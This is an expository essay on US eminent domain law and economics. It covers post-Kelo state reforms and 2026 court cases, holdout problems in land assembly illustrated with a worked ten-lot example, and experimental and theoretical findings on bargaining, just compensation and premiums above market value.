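Louisiana shows how much a written reform depends on the judges who apply it. Its 2006 amendment forbids taking property for the predominant use of a private party, lists the public purposes that qualify, and bars courts from considering economic development or tax revenue. In 2018 the state's supreme court nevertheless let a public port authority take a private port. Ragone (2021) criticizes that decision as highly deferential and an uncharacteristic expansion of eminent domain in the state.

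The court was stricter in March 2026. The port authority of Plaquemines Parish wanted 29 acres belonging to Tuan Nguyen for a 630-acre natural gas export complex, and had deposited $441,600 as compensation. It planned to own the land and lease it to a private company, Venture Global. Public ports are on the amendment's list, so the authority thought the taking was allowed. Penzato (2026), in *Plaquemines Port Harbor & Terminal District vs. Tuan Nguyen*, wrote for the court that the port would not be public despite its public owner, because only Venture Global would use it, to ship its own gas. In the 2018 case, by contrast, the port had continued to serve the public under a private operator.

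The court ruled against the authority even though a concurring justice was willing to assume that its intentions were benevolent. The taking might therefore well have passed Kennedy's test in *Kelo*, under which courts look for hidden favoritism. The court later refused to rehear the case, and the gas project will not go ahead, according to the Plaquemines Gazette's *State Supreme Court Denies Rehearing in Port Expropriation Case*. The ruling may affect more than ports. *House Concurrent Resolution No. 61* (Owen, 2026) directs the Louisiana State Law Institute to report by February 2027 on whether the state laws that give private companies the power of eminent domain are still valid, a question that worries the carbon capture industry.

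### The federal rule and its critics

State reforms do not change what the federal Constitution permits, so an owner in a state without them is protected only by the limits *Kelo* sets on takings. A federal appeals court let a Texas city take a family's shrimping business for economic development, but Berliner notes that a state trial court later found the same taking illegal under Texas's new statute.

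The developer in Utica whose lot was taken for a rival's parking was in that position. A New York appeals court upheld the taking in 2024, in *Bowers Development v. Oneida County Industrial Development Agency*, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025. The taking came very close to the one-to-one transfer that Stevens had left for a later case. Claeys and colleagues count four current justices who have expressed interest in overruling or revisiting *Kelo*. The Court needs only four votes to hear a case, so presumably at least one of the four did not vote to hear *Bowers*.

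Contributors to the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s anniversary symposium disagree about who should limit takings. Bullock and Berliner want the Supreme Court to overrule *Kelo*, arguing that a constitutional right should not depend on which state an owner lives in. Richard Epstein would have judges apply intermediate scrutiny, a stricter test than rational-basis review. He reasons that the Court stopped deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of their own statutes in 2024, and that local development agencies have no better claim to deference. Thomas Merrill, by contrast, reads "for public use" as a rule about when the government must pay, and thinks the political process can restrain takings that homeowners dislike.

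Merrill's position is most persuasive where the threatened owners are numerous and organized, but often they are neither. Earlier evidence that takings fall on the poor came mainly from slum clearance, but Berliner cites a study by Carpenter and Ross, which found that areas governments targeted between 2003 and 2007 were more likely than surrounding areas to be poor and to have minority residents. In *Public Use, Exclusionary Zoning, and Democracy*, Somin (2025) argues that stronger judicial review would give such people a voice they lack in the political process.

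Levine-Schnur and Wagner would keep *Kelo* but require governments to support their forecasts with evidence, much as they must study a project's environmental effects. This modest change could have mattered in New London, where, as Bullock and Berliner recall, the developer testified at trial that the office building planned for some of the lots would not be built.

### Taking land to house the homeless

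Strict rules can also stop cities from taking land for homeless shelters and low-income housing. Been and Chang argue in *From Kelo to Grants Pass v. Johnson* that cities should be able to take land for both. On one night in January 2024, 771,480 people in the United States were homeless, more than a third of them without shelter. In *Grants Pass* (2024), the Supreme Court let cities ban sleeping outdoors on public property, so a town can push homeless people toward its neighbors.

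Been and Chang argue that a city may need eminent domain to site a shelter, even though a shelter does not require a large site and could in principle go in many places, because the law rules out many of them. Fair-housing rules discourage cities from concentrating shelters in poor neighborhoods, residents need public transport, and zoning excludes many of the remaining sites. Some of the owners who are left, whom Been and Chang call "hold-inclined", would sell but fear their neighbors' anger. A forced sale lets them say they had no choice.

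This is an unusually mild use of force if the owner really is willing. But a city has difficulty telling such an owner from one who wants more money or one who wants to stay, and Been and Chang admit that the first distinction may be hard to draw in practice. The city could reduce the risk of misjudging owners by taking only land whose owner privately agrees, though it would then be helping the owner mislead the neighbors.

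A ban on economic-development takings would not necessarily block shelters, since the case for a shelter does not rest on tax revenue. Laws that forbid transfers to private parties are a bigger obstacle, because charities and private firms run most shelters. A rule like Louisiana's amendment, which would stop a taking for a company's gas terminal, could also stop one for a charity's shelter.

### What the public's rejection shows

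An unpopular ruling can still be correct, because a poll can't show what the Fifth Amendment meant in 1791 or whether a hotel will create jobs. Neighbors also often object to shelters that a city badly needs.

Unlike neighbors who oppose a shelter, most people who objected to *Kelo* had no home at stake. They seem to have thought that the city had wronged someone else. In a 2023 study that Levine-Schnur and Wagner cite, 90 percent of respondents said that taking property from the poor for economic development violates their rights, while only 50 percent said the same of denying a permit for a demonstration.

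Some critics objected to unequal treatment. New London's plan spared the Italian Dramatic Club, a private men's club with connections in state politics. Bullock and Berliner write that the club's leaders met with the development corporation and a Pfizer executive, and that planners then moved a road to save the building. The homeowners were invited only to the public hearings. Their land made up 1.54 of the plan's 90 acres, and after planners had moved a road for the club, it was hard to believe that they could not have accommodated the homeowners too.

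The polls bear most directly on the argument that owners consent to eminent domain through their representatives. The public's silence during decades of takings for private redevelopment is much weaker evidence of consent if people did not know about them. When they found out, most rejected the power, including many who might have gained from the extra tax revenue. The polls matter less to the argument from necessity, since a road may have to cross a particular field whatever voters think. The reforms raise the same doubt about consent. If only 13 percent of people know whether their state's law works, their acceptance of a symbolic ban is no better evidence of consent than their silence was before 2005.

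## Necessity: holdouts and the economic case for compulsory land assembly

If owners never really agreed that the state could take their homes for redevelopment, the case for taking them has to rest largely on necessity. Economists have a fairly precise version of that argument. They start by conceding that a buyer with a better use for a property normally doesn't need force because they can outbid the owner, as the apartment builder could in the earlier example of the house.

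When a project needs many parcels and is worth little without all of them, any one owner can stop it by refusing to sell. An owner who does so is called a holdout. A strategic holdout recognizes this power and refuses a good offer in the hope of a better one, while a sincere holdout values the property more than the price offered.

### Ten lots

Suppose a builder wants ten neighboring lots for apartments. Each lot has a market price of $250,000, but its owner values it at $300,000. The combined site would be worth $4 million to the builder, and the owners value their lots at $3 million in total, so a sale would create a surplus of $1 million. At $350,000 a lot, each owner would gain $50,000 and the builder $500,000.

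But if nine owners settle for $350,000, the tenth can ask for almost $850,000 and the builder will still do better to buy than to walk away. Every owner would like to be the tenth, but if each asks for $410,000, the total comes to $4.1 million, the builder gives up, and everyone loses. Cunningham (2013) notes that owners' uncertainty about the size of the surplus may make this worse. An ask of $410,000 would seem modest to an owner who thinks the site is worth $5 million.

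A government can rescue the project by condemning the lots at market price. The owners lose $50,000 each, but the taking still creates the full $1 million, so it is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement.

Now suppose that each owner values the lot at $450,000. Together the lots are worth more to their owners than the site is to the builder, and the owners are right to refuse. A taking at market price still goes through:

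| | Owners value each lot at $300,000 | Owners value each lot at $450,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the owners | $3 million | $4.5 million |
| Value to the builder | $4 million | $4 million |
| Payment at market price | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Builder's gain | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Owners' loss | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Net result | $1 million gained | $0.5 million destroyed |

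The condemning authority cannot tell whether owners are holding out strategically or sincerely, because in both cases the market price is the same, the builder is equally eager, and the owners turn down $400,000. Compulsion at market price therefore removes both kinds of holdout. Susette Kelo and the other New London owners seem to have been sincere, since by Justice O'Connor's account they were not after more money.

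These mistakes also follow a pattern. Kominers and Weyl, in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* (2012), warn that if projects are most valuable in places that owners also value highly, developers who can use eminent domain will tend to pick the sites where it does the most harm. In New London, for instance, the waterfront appealed to both Kelo and the planners.

### Property rules and liability rules

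*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed 1972) introduced the terms lawyers use to describe the choice between bargaining and compulsion. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must buy it at a price its owner accepts, while under a liability rule, someone may take it by paying a price set by a court or another public body. The same house can be protected by a property rule against the neighbors and by a liability rule against a city with the power of eminent domain.

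Calabresi and Melamed favored liability rules where bargaining would cost too much. In their example, the 100,000 residents of a town would pay an average of $100 each for a park, or $10 million in all. The land belongs to 1,000 owners, who value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all. The park is worth more than the land, but the owners may hold out for a share of the $2 million difference. The residents may also prevent the purchase by pretending not to care about the park, so that others pay for it. The town can solve the first problem by taking the land and the second by taxing the residents.

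The apartment builder faces holdouts but not free riders, because a tenant who doesn't pay doesn't get an apartment. *Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use* uses this distinction to interpret the public-use clause. The distinction also exposes a gap in many arguments for economic-development takings. If a project's benefits spread to people who won't pay for them, the city has a reason to subsidize the project, but it needs a further reason to condemn land for it.

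Calabresi and Melamed acknowledged a weakness of liability rules. If an owner asks for $12,000 when the neighbors sold identical parcels for $10,000, nobody can tell whether that owner is bluffing or is attached to the land. Their defense of eminent domain therefore depends on whether the bargaining it avoids would cost more than the mistakes and legal expenses it causes. Suppose a town could build a park without force by spending $1 million to keep freeloaders out and $500,000 on advertising and cocktail parties to coax honest prices from the landowners. The $1.5 million would be wasted if officials could have set the prices for less.

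### Thin and thick markets

Thomas Merrill's *The Economics of Public Use* (1986) distinguishes thick markets, in which many sellers offer close substitutes, from thin ones, in which a buyer needs a particular property and its owner can charge far more than it would otherwise fetch. Bargaining is likely to be costly in thin markets, which is where eminent domain is useful. A market can be thin even when the buyer needs land from only one owner, as it was for the Utah farmer who needed a ditch across a neighbor's land. Kelly's *The "Public Use" Requirement in Eminent Domain Law* (2006) gives the example of a town with only one hill suitable for a mobile telephone tower.

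Merrill also noted that eminent domain is expensive. The government has to obtain legal authority, file a suit, pay for an appraisal and go through a hearing. A city that could buy any of a dozen office buildings at the going price therefore has a good reason to buy one rather than condemn it. The expense is a much weaker restraint when the party that wants the land does not bear it. In Poletown, the public bore nearly all of the cost, so the expense gave General Motors little reason to look elsewhere.

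Buyers can also make a market thin by their own choices. A builder who has bought nine lots on a block badly needs the tenth, but could have chosen another block at the outset, or signed contracts that took effect only if all ten owners sold. If the law let builders condemn the last lot whenever they had bought the others, they would have less reason to take such precautions.

### What bargaining theory rules out

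One might hope that a cleverer way of bargaining would make force unnecessary. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that there are limits to this even with one seller and one buyer. Suppose each knows only their own value for a house, and either of them might turn out to value it more. No procedure can then do all of the following:

- produce a sale whenever the buyer values the house more;
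- leave both parties free to walk away;
- work without money from outside;
- give both parties no reason to misstate their values.

Sellers gain by overstating their value and buyers by understating theirs. To remove this temptation completely, a procedure would have to give each side the whole surplus, which would take twice the surplus the sale creates. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and $400,000, even the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least $100,000 higher than the seller's, and it loses about 16 percent of the possible gains. Economists are still working out the exceptions. For example, Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study when two people can trade efficiently if there are two assets.

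This theorem alone is a poor argument for eminent domain, because it applies equally to the sale of a used car. Some worthwhile sales of every kind fall through, but hardly anyone thinks buyers should be able to force them.

The failures become much more serious with many owners. Kominers and Weyl imagine a buyer who needs 100 parcels and makes offers generous enough that each owner has a 95 percent chance of accepting. If the owners decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is 0.95 to the 100th power, which is less than 1 percent. With ten owners it is about 60 percent. The purchase can fail even when nobody is bluffing, because in a large enough group someone will probably want to stay.

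George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved a more general result in 1990. If every parcel is essential, then under any voluntary procedure without outside money, the chance of a deal falls toward zero as the number of owners grows. In a large group, a single owner's claim hardly affects whether the deal happens, so the owner can exaggerate at little risk. The buyer ends up having to pay everyone as if they had the highest plausible value. Suppose owners' values range from $250,000 to $450,000 and average $300,000. A site worth $400,000 a lot would create a large surplus, but with enough owners the buyer would need about $450,000 a lot to get everyone's consent. (A buyer who could afford that much would have no difficulty.)

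Competition between owners can help to varying degrees, depending on what the project needs. Suppose each owner has a 50 percent chance of selling. A road with ten sections, each of which could use any one of ten parcels, has about a 99 percent chance of getting its land, provided the parcels connect. A shopping mall that needs all ten lots on any one of ten sites has only about a 1 percent chance. These figures follow from Kominers and Weyl's formulas, and they cast some doubt on the usual legal view that railroads need compulsion and shopping malls do not. A railroad that can go around an owner who refuses to sell may need compulsion less than a mall does.

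### Land assembly in the laboratory

Experiments with small groups suggest that holdouts delay deals more often than they prevent them. *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) found that holding out was common and paid off on average, but that nearly all the exchanges eventually took place when bargaining could last several rounds. *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) calculated that assembly failed in an average of 9.8 percent of cases across earlier experiments, with rates from zero to 59.4 percent.

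Winn and McCarter (2016), in *Who's Holding Out?*, tested whether eminent domain improves land assembly. One student played a buyer who needed two parcels, and two others played the owners. Each parcel was worth between 50 and 100 points to its owner, and the pair was worth between 100 and 250 points to the buyer. Players knew these ranges but not one another's values. The buyer could make offers for up to five rounds, and each round of delay reduced everyone's earnings by 5 percent. In a second version of the game, the buyer could force a sale at a price that depended on how much each side spent on a contest resembling a lawsuit. In a third, the buyer could not force a sale but could buy a substitute worth 20 percent less from another seller.

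When buyers could not use compulsion or a substitute for it, they completed 23 of the 32 assemblies that would have created a surplus. Sellers turned down a profitable offer in 22.6 percent of cases. Buyers also contributed to the failures, since 60 percent of their final offers were lower than the offer that theory predicted would earn them the most.

In the published version, Winn and McCarter (2017) report that participants lost 18.8 percent of the available surplus when buyers had neither eminent domain nor a substitute, 19.4 percent when buyers could use eminent domain, and 10.1 percent when a substitute was available. Eminent domain nearly eliminated delay, but the players spent about as much on the contest as they saved by avoiding delay, and buyers took some parcels that were worth more to their owners.

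The result for eminent domain depends a good deal on the cost of going to court, and the players spent about three times as much as theory predicted. Real cases can also be expensive. In 2013 Modesto, California, paid $120,000 for a strip of land and $180,000 in legal fees. DeSantis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kitchens and Roomets that used a fixed court fee and four sellers. In that experiment, eminent domain did about as well as contracts that took effect only if all four sold. But the fee for taking a single property was a quarter of the available gains, and a lower fee would presumably have made eminent domain look better.

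These experiments are good evidence that a few owners can usually reach a deal. We can't learn much from them about hundreds of owners, because the theory predicts serious trouble only as the number of owners grows. Competition also worked well in an easy case, where the substitute had a single owner.

### Buying in secret

Developers often assemble land from many owners without force, which Kelly attributes to secrecy. They hire agents who approach owners separately and often don't know about the larger project. An owner who has never heard of the apartments has no reason to hold out for a share of their value. In the ten-lot example, owners who value their lots at $300,000 would accept $320,000, and the builder would get the site for $3.2 million. If they valued their lots at $450,000, they would refuse, and the builder would learn that the project isn't worth doing. Secret purchase thus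 separates sincere owners from strategic ones, which compulsory purchase at market price cannot do.

Disney bought land for its Florida theme park in this way in the 1960s, sometimes for little more than $100 an acre. Harvard University secretly bought 14 parcels in Boston for $88 million. Kelly's most impressive case is West Palm Beach, Florida, where two developers using 20 brokers bought more than 300 parcels from 240 owners in nine months.

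Governments can seldom buy land in secret. A city that wants an airport has to consult airlines, regulators and the affected neighborhoods before it buys any land, and secret buying would let officials tip off their friends. Kelly therefore concludes that governments need eminent domain for their own projects but should generally not use it for private developers. Kelly would not allow condemnation even if owners discover a private project halfway through, because developers who could count on condemnation would have little reason to keep their plans quiet. If a project has large benefits that the developer cannot collect, Kelly would usually have the government subsidize it after the developer has bought the land.

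Kelly's examples are successes, though, and a secret assembly that fails may never be reported. A developer who needs rezoning also has to buy land before knowing whether the city will allow the project. Secrecy also raises a moral problem, since it works by keeping owners from learning what their land is worth to the buyer. In the example, the owners get only $200,000 of the $1 million surplus. Boston's mayor was furious with Harvard, and the university spent time and money repairing relations with the city. Kelly replies that people resent eminent domain even more, which is plausible, since an owner who dislikes an anonymous offer can turn it down.

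### Letting the neighbors decide

Heller and Hills (2008), in *Land Assembly Districts*, propose that the owners in a district decide together whether to sell, much as members of a condominium do, and share in the gains. No owner could block a sale alone, but the group could reject it. Collective decisions about land have precedents. Owners in eighteenth-century Britain voted on enclosing farmland, according to Kominers and Weyl, and the Cato Institute's *Reassembling Fragmented Land* describes related methods of uniting divided holdings in Frankfurt, Japan, Korea and Taiwan.

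A majority vote ignores how much each owner has at stake. Suppose the builder offers $4 million for the ten lots, to be divided equally. If six owners value their lots at $300,000 and four at $600,000, the sale passes by six votes to four, even though the owners value the lots at $4.2 million in total. If instead four owners value their lots at $300,000 and six at $420,000, the sale fails, even though the total is only $3.72 million. *Direct Voting by Property Owners*, which proposes one vote per owner, would confine such votes to issues on which the owners' stakes are high and similar. That excludes many older neighborhoods, where lifelong residents and landlords own neighboring lots.

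The district may also hold out as a group. Still, it reduces a negotiation with ten owners to one between a single seller and a single buyer, where theory predicts that some good deals will fail but not nearly all of them.

Kominers and Weyl (2011), in *Concordance Among Holdouts*, propose a procedure called concordance that tries to account for how strongly owners feel. It fixes each owner's share of the price in advance, based on the best estimate of what the property is worth to that owner. The estimate must draw on other people's information, so owners cannot raise their payment by exaggerating. (A self-assessed tax would instead discourage exaggeration by taxing owners on the price they named.) The owners then accept or reject the buyer's offer through a collective procedure, which can be combined with an auction among several buyers.

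*Concordance among Holdouts*, an earlier draft by Kominers and Weyl (2010), adds a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they impose on others, to make owners answer honestly. Suppose nine owners value their lots at $300,000 each and would each get $400,000 from the sale. If the tenth owner blocks it, the others lose $900,000 in total, and a tax of this kind would charge the tenth owner that amount. If the tenth owner values their lot at $900,000, selling it for $400,000 would cost them $500,000, which is less than the tax, so they do better to sell. If they value it at $1.5 million, selling would cost them $1.1 million, so they do better to pay the tax and block the sale.

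The outcome is efficient in both cases, but the owner in the second case has to pay $900,000 to keep the house. Someone who loves the house but has modest savings could not afford that. Kominers and Weyl also acknowledge that procedures of this type are vulnerable to collusion and may not balance their budget, while simpler ones require a planner to know a lot about how owners' values vary.

### Which takings the argument supports

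The argument is strongest for a project that needs particular land, that a government must plan in public, and that is worth far more than the owners could plausibly claim for their property. If the ten-lot site were worth $10 million as part of an airport, taking it would create a surplus even if every owner sincerely valued their lot at $450,000. Winn and McCarter recommend eminent domain only for very large gains, and give the example of a road through mountains with a single pass. If there is a second pass, even a worse one, the owners along the first have less power to hold out.

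The holdout argument does not support taking a single ordinary lot because someone else would use it better. The homeowner may bluff about the lowest price they would accept, but so may anyone selling a house, and the apartment builder can look for a lot on the next street. The argument also does not support the takings for parking in Utica and Illinois. In Illinois, the racetrack could have built a garage instead.

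Poletown is a harder case. General Motors wanted a whole neighborhood within about a year, and everyone knew about the plan. Voluntary purchase would have been very difficult under those conditions, so Detroit may well have needed force to assemble the land. But that does not show that the land was worth more to General Motors than to the people living there. Many of them were retired and settled, so some who refused to sell probably wanted to stay rather than hold out for a higher price. The builder in the ten-lot example at least pays the market price of the lots. General Motors paid about 4 percent of what the site cost the public, which is very weak evidence that the company valued the land more than its owners did.

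## Just compensation and the losses that market price leaves out

General Motors' small payment would matter less if somebody had fully compensated the people of Poletown for what they lost. In the ten-lot example, if each lot was worth $450,000 to its owner and the apartment builder had to pay that amount, the builder would owe $4.5 million for a site worth $4 million and would give up. Full compensation would prevent this wasteful taking without a judge having to evaluate the builder's plans.

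When the government takes property, American courts usually award the owner its market price, which leaves out any value the property has to the owner above that price.

### How courts arrive at the price

An appraiser starts from the property's highest and best use, a rule whose leading case is *Boom Co. v. Patterson* (1878). Patterson owned three islands in the Mississippi that, together with the river's west bank, made an excellent site for a boom, a floating barrier that holds logs. A jury valued the islands at $9,358.33 with that use and $300 without it. The trial court ordered a new trial unless Patterson accepted $5,500, which he did, and the Supreme Court upheld the award. Justice Field reasoned that an owner may count any use for which the land is suited, given what the community needs now or can reasonably expect to need soon.

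The appraiser then removes value that the government's own project created. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), a federal dam in California was going to flood a railroad, and the government needed land for new tracks. The project had raised land prices. The Court held that owners could not claim the increase if their land had probably been part of the project since the government committed to it, but could if their land had merely been nearby and the government later decided to take it too. Suppose a farm was worth $100,000 before the government announced a dam and $160,000 afterward. Its owner gets $100,000 if the original plan probably included the farm, and $160,000 if it did not.

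This rule saves the government from paying prices that its own spending has inflated. But a neighbor whose farm the government never needed keeps the extra $60,000, so the owner whose land is taken ends up worse off.

Courts measure just compensation by "the owner's loss, not the taker's gain", as the Supreme Court put it in *United States v. Causby* (1946). Justice Thomas repeated the line in *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026).

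As a result, the taker keeps the surplus. When the owners in the ten-lot example value their lots at $300,000, the builder gains $500,000 more than the taking creates, and the owners lose that $500,000.

The owners might answer that the highest and best use of each lot is as part of an apartment site. *Olson* allows that argument only if a private buyer had a reasonable prospect of combining the lots without condemning them. But the economic case for compulsion is that holdouts would probably prevent a private buyer from doing so. The more convincing that case is, the weaker the owners' claim to any of the site's extra value.

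Letting the taker keep the surplus is easier to defend when the taker is the public. An owner who loses a field to a road can at least drive on the road, and other taxpayers would have to pay for any larger award. These reasons are much weaker when a private developer ends up with the land. Nadler and Diamond (2008) report in *Eminent Domain and the Psychology of Property Rights* that Krier and Serkin proposed in 2004 that compensation for such takings should reflect the project's expected economic benefits. If the builder had to share half of its $1.5 million gain, each owner would get $325,000. Owners who value their lots at $300,000 would gain $25,000 each, but those who value them at $450,000 would still lose $125,000 each. A court would also have to find out what the site is worth to the builder, who has a strong incentive to understate it.

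### A house sold for a tax debt

In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided whether a government must pay market value when it takes a house to collect a tax. Isabella County, Michigan, foreclosed on the Pung family's home over a debt of $2,241.93. The county had assessed the house at $194,400 but sold it at auction for $76,008. Less than 18 months later, the buyer resold it for $195,000.

The county at first kept all the money. Lower courts ordered it to hand over the $73,766.07 that remained after the debt, but the family wanted the market value. Justice Alito's opinion in *Pung* held that the auction price is the right baseline, at least if the county conducts the sale fairly by the historical standards of tax sales. He found that English and American governments had for centuries returned only the surplus from such sales. He also gave the example of a county that is owed $20,000, seizes a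 house worth $100,000 and sells it at auction for $60,000. If the county owed the former owner market value less the debt, it would have to pay $80,000 and would lose $20,000 by collecting the tax.

That argument fits badly with the principle that only the owner's loss counts. Thomas wrote in a separate opinion, most of which Justice Gorsuch joined, that a county's wish to avoid losing money is irrelevant to what it owes. Thomas also thought the Pungs had never owed the tax, and his preliminary view was that history could not justify paying them less than market value. The Court sent the case back to a lower court, which may consider whether the county treated the family unfairly, provided the family raised that argument in time.

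The ruling leaves market value as the default in eminent domain, though Alito noted that it has never been the only permissible measure. Inverse Condemnation (2026), a blog by one of the family's lawyers, also reads the decision as limited to tax sales. The limit makes sense because, as Alito stressed, someone who owes tax can usually prevent the sale by borrowing against the house or selling it first, while Susette Kelo could not prevent the taking of her house in either way.

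### Who pays for the owner's lawyer

*Hoffmann v. WBI Energy Transmission, Inc.* concerns how much a private company owes when it condemns land under a federal law. The Court heard argument on November 9, 2026, and had not ruled by late November.

WBI needed easements, which are rights to use strips of other people's land, for a 12-mile gas pipeline across ranches in North Dakota. According to the ranchers' lawyers in *Brief for Petitioners* (Braaten, McNamara and colleagues, 2026), the company wanted to pay only the amount by which the pipeline would lower the land's market value. The ranchers wanted the price that oil companies without the power of eminent domain had paid for similar easements.

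The two methods can give very different figures. If a ranch is worth $1 million without the pipeline and $990,000 with it, the company's method gives $10,000. An oil company that needed the rancher's consent might have paid $60,000 for the same strip, because the rancher could have held out for part of the route's value to the company. The ranchers were in effect asking for a share of that surplus. A trial judge, applying North Dakota law, let them use the evidence, and the company soon settled.

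The remaining dispute is over more than $383,000 in legal fees, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Supreme Court to Decide Landowner Request for Pipeline Legal Fees* (2026). North Dakota counts an owner's reasonable legal costs as part of just compensation, while under federal law owners generally pay their own. The federal statute does not specify which rule applies. Four federal appeals courts had chosen state law in pipeline cases, but a fifth ruled that a company using federal power owes only what the federal government would owe. The choice of law can also affect the price of the land. Courthouse News reported that in a 2019 Pennsylvania case, state law would have cost the pipeline company about $1 million more.

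The ranchers' best argument is that the United States pays less because it is a sovereign with immunity from many claims, and Congress never gave that immunity to gas companies. But E&E News' *Trump administration backs pipeline company in eminent domain case* reported that the government supports the pipeline company, WBI, and the justices seemed to as well. Law360's *Justices Signal Support For Feds In Pipeline Payout Fight* described the Court as inclined toward federal law. Chief Justice Roberts told the ranchers' lawyer, "I don't understand why this isn't an easy case" (Reason, *Supreme Court seems skeptical of property owners in natural gas pipeline case*, 2026). He thought it more efficient for a private developer to get land on the government's terms.

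Legal fees can leave an owner with less than full compensation. An owner who spends $40,000 proving that a lot is worth $250,000 ends up with $210,000. An owner who expects this may accept an offer of $215,000 rather than contest it, even though the law entitles them to $250,000.

### What else an owner loses

Even $250,000 with all fees paid may not fully compensate an owner who values the property above its market price. This extra value, called subjective value, is $50,000 per lot for the ten owners in one version of the example and $200,000 per lot in the other.

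Much of the value that market price leaves out comes from attachment to a place where someone has raised children or rebuilt the kitchen. Some comes from living near friends and relatives, who may scatter when a city clears a whole neighborhood. Moving also takes money and effort that the price of the old house does not cover. The calculation of market value gives no weight to an owner's wish to stay. Justice Scalia raised this at the *Kelo* argument, when he asked whether it counted for nothing that one of the owners wanted to stay in the house she had lived in all her life.

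Fennell (2016) distinguishes subjective value from two other losses that a market-price award leaves out. An owner who cannot refuse to sell loses the chance to bargain for part of the surplus and the freedom to decide when to sell, even if they have no attachment to the house. Garnett writes in a post on the Volokh Conspiracy that people consistently demand more for a thing they own than they would have paid for it, which psychologists call the endowment effect.

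Nadler and Diamond tried to measure these losses. They asked 568 volunteers to imagine that a county wanted their $200,000 home and was offering a very similar house nearby, also worth $200,000, plus all moving expenses. If they refused, the county could force a sale for $200,000 and pay nothing toward the move. About 19 percent accepted without asking for more. About 36 percent wanted at least $100,000 more, and another 9.4 percent would not sell at any price.

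The answers depended heavily on how long the family had owned the property. Among participants who named a price, those told two years asked for an average of $27,200 extra, and those told 100 years asked for $75,500. The share who refused to sell at any price rose from 5.2 to 13.7 percent. Whether the county wanted the land for a children's hospital or a shopping mall had no statistically significant effect on the price, though participants thought the hospital was a much better reason to ask.

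In a second experiment with 313 people, the offer came from a private developer and did not mention eminent domain. The average demand was $78,400 after two years of ownership and $370,000 after 100 years, and 15 percent refused to sell at all.

The participants were answering questions about imaginary houses, and some may have been bargaining, as real owners do. The amounts also depended heavily on how the question was asked. In the first experiment, people who chose from a list of amounts asked for $67,000 on average, while people who wrote in their own figure asked for $32,000. The study is good evidence that attachment grows with time and that a minority feel very strongly, but poor evidence of how much any particular owner should be paid.

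### What owners are paid in practice

Owners often do not receive even market value. Munch (1976), in *Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*, examined three Chicago urban renewal projects from the 1960s. Munch used ordinary sales in similar neighborhoods to estimate what each condemned parcel would have sold for, then compared this with what the city paid. The owner of a $7,000 parcel received about $5,000, the owner of a $13,000 parcel roughly broke even, and the owner of a $40,000 parcel could receive two or three times its market value.

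Munch attributes this pattern to the cost of going to court, which would produce it even if judges were impartial. Any case takes a minimum number of hours, and a lawyer working for a share of the award will not put many into a $7,000 building. The city can argue several similar parcels together and reuse what it has learned from earlier cases. The owner of an expensive property can afford better lawyers and appraisers than the city's rules allow it to hire. Errors in the estimated market values could account for some of the pattern, as Munch acknowledged, but probably not all of it.

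More recent figures from New York differ. Chang (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements*, used about 80,000 sales to estimate the market value of 430 properties whose owners settled with the city between 1990 and 2002. More than half of the owners got less than market value and about 40 percent got more. Many payments were less than half of market value or more than one and a half times it. Chang blamed inaccurate appraisal methods that leave room for bias, and found no factor that predicted which owners would be paid well.

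The Chicago data included court awards as well as settlements, and Munch found that awards rose more steeply with a property's value than settlements did. That may explain part of the difference. Either way, the New York results weaken the argument that courts should use market value because they can at least measure it.

In *The Neglected Political Economy of Eminent Domain*, Garnett thinks that scholars have exaggerated how badly owners do by looking at what the Constitution requires and ignoring what officials actually pay. Garnett points to relocation assistance and settlements above market value. Officials also avoid some of the places people value most. In the 1950s, for example, Chicago rerouted its freeways to spare Catholic churches.

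Relocation payments help, and the 40 percent of New York owners who settled for more than market value support Garnett's point about settlements. The freeways are weaker evidence, because officials may have spared churches out of concern that a large parish could make trouble for the mayor, rather than because people loved the buildings. Nor do officials always spare churches, since Detroit condemned six in Poletown.

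### Adding a percentage

A simple remedy is to pay everyone more than market value. Michigan amended its constitution in reaction to *Kelo* to require at least 125 percent of market value for a person's main home, and Missouri pays 150 percent for property that has been in the same family for 50 years or more. Much earlier, New Hampshire's mill act added 50 percent to landowners' damages. Macia notes that Richard Epstein relied on the act to defend the same premium for present-day transfers between private parties.

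Bonuses of this size change who gains from the ten-lot project. They do not tell a good taking from a bad one.

| Payment per lot | Builder's gain | Owner who values the lot at $300,000 | Owner who values the lot at $450,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 (market price) | $1.5 million | loses $50,000 | loses $200,000 |
| $312,500 (125 percent) | $875,000 | gains $12,500 | loses $137,500 |
| $375,000 (150 percent) | $250,000 | gains $75,000 | loses $75,000 |
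| $500,000 (200 percent) | none, so no taking | keeps the lot | keeps the lot |

If every owner values their lot at $300,000, a 25 percent bonus over market price is enough to make the taking a Pareto improvement. If they all value it at $450,000, the taking goes ahead at 125 or 150 percent of market price and still destroys $500,000 in value. The builder drops out only when the payment exceeds 160 percent, which also stops the worthwhile project in the first case. No percentage can block only the harmful taking, because the bonus depends on market price, which is the same in both cases.

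A bonus screens out projects that would produce little gain. A builder who valued the site at only $3 million would take it at market price but not at 125 percent of that price. If the owners valued their lots at $450,000 each, the bonus would prevent a loss of $1.5 million.

Ackerman proposes a multiplier that rises with the years an owner has lived in the home. This could separate the two versions of the example if the owners who value their lots at $450,000 have been there for decades and the others have just arrived. Nadler and Diamond's results suggest that years of ownership are a reasonable but rough guide to attachment. Some participants would have moved for nothing extra even after 100 years, and some refused to move at any price after two.

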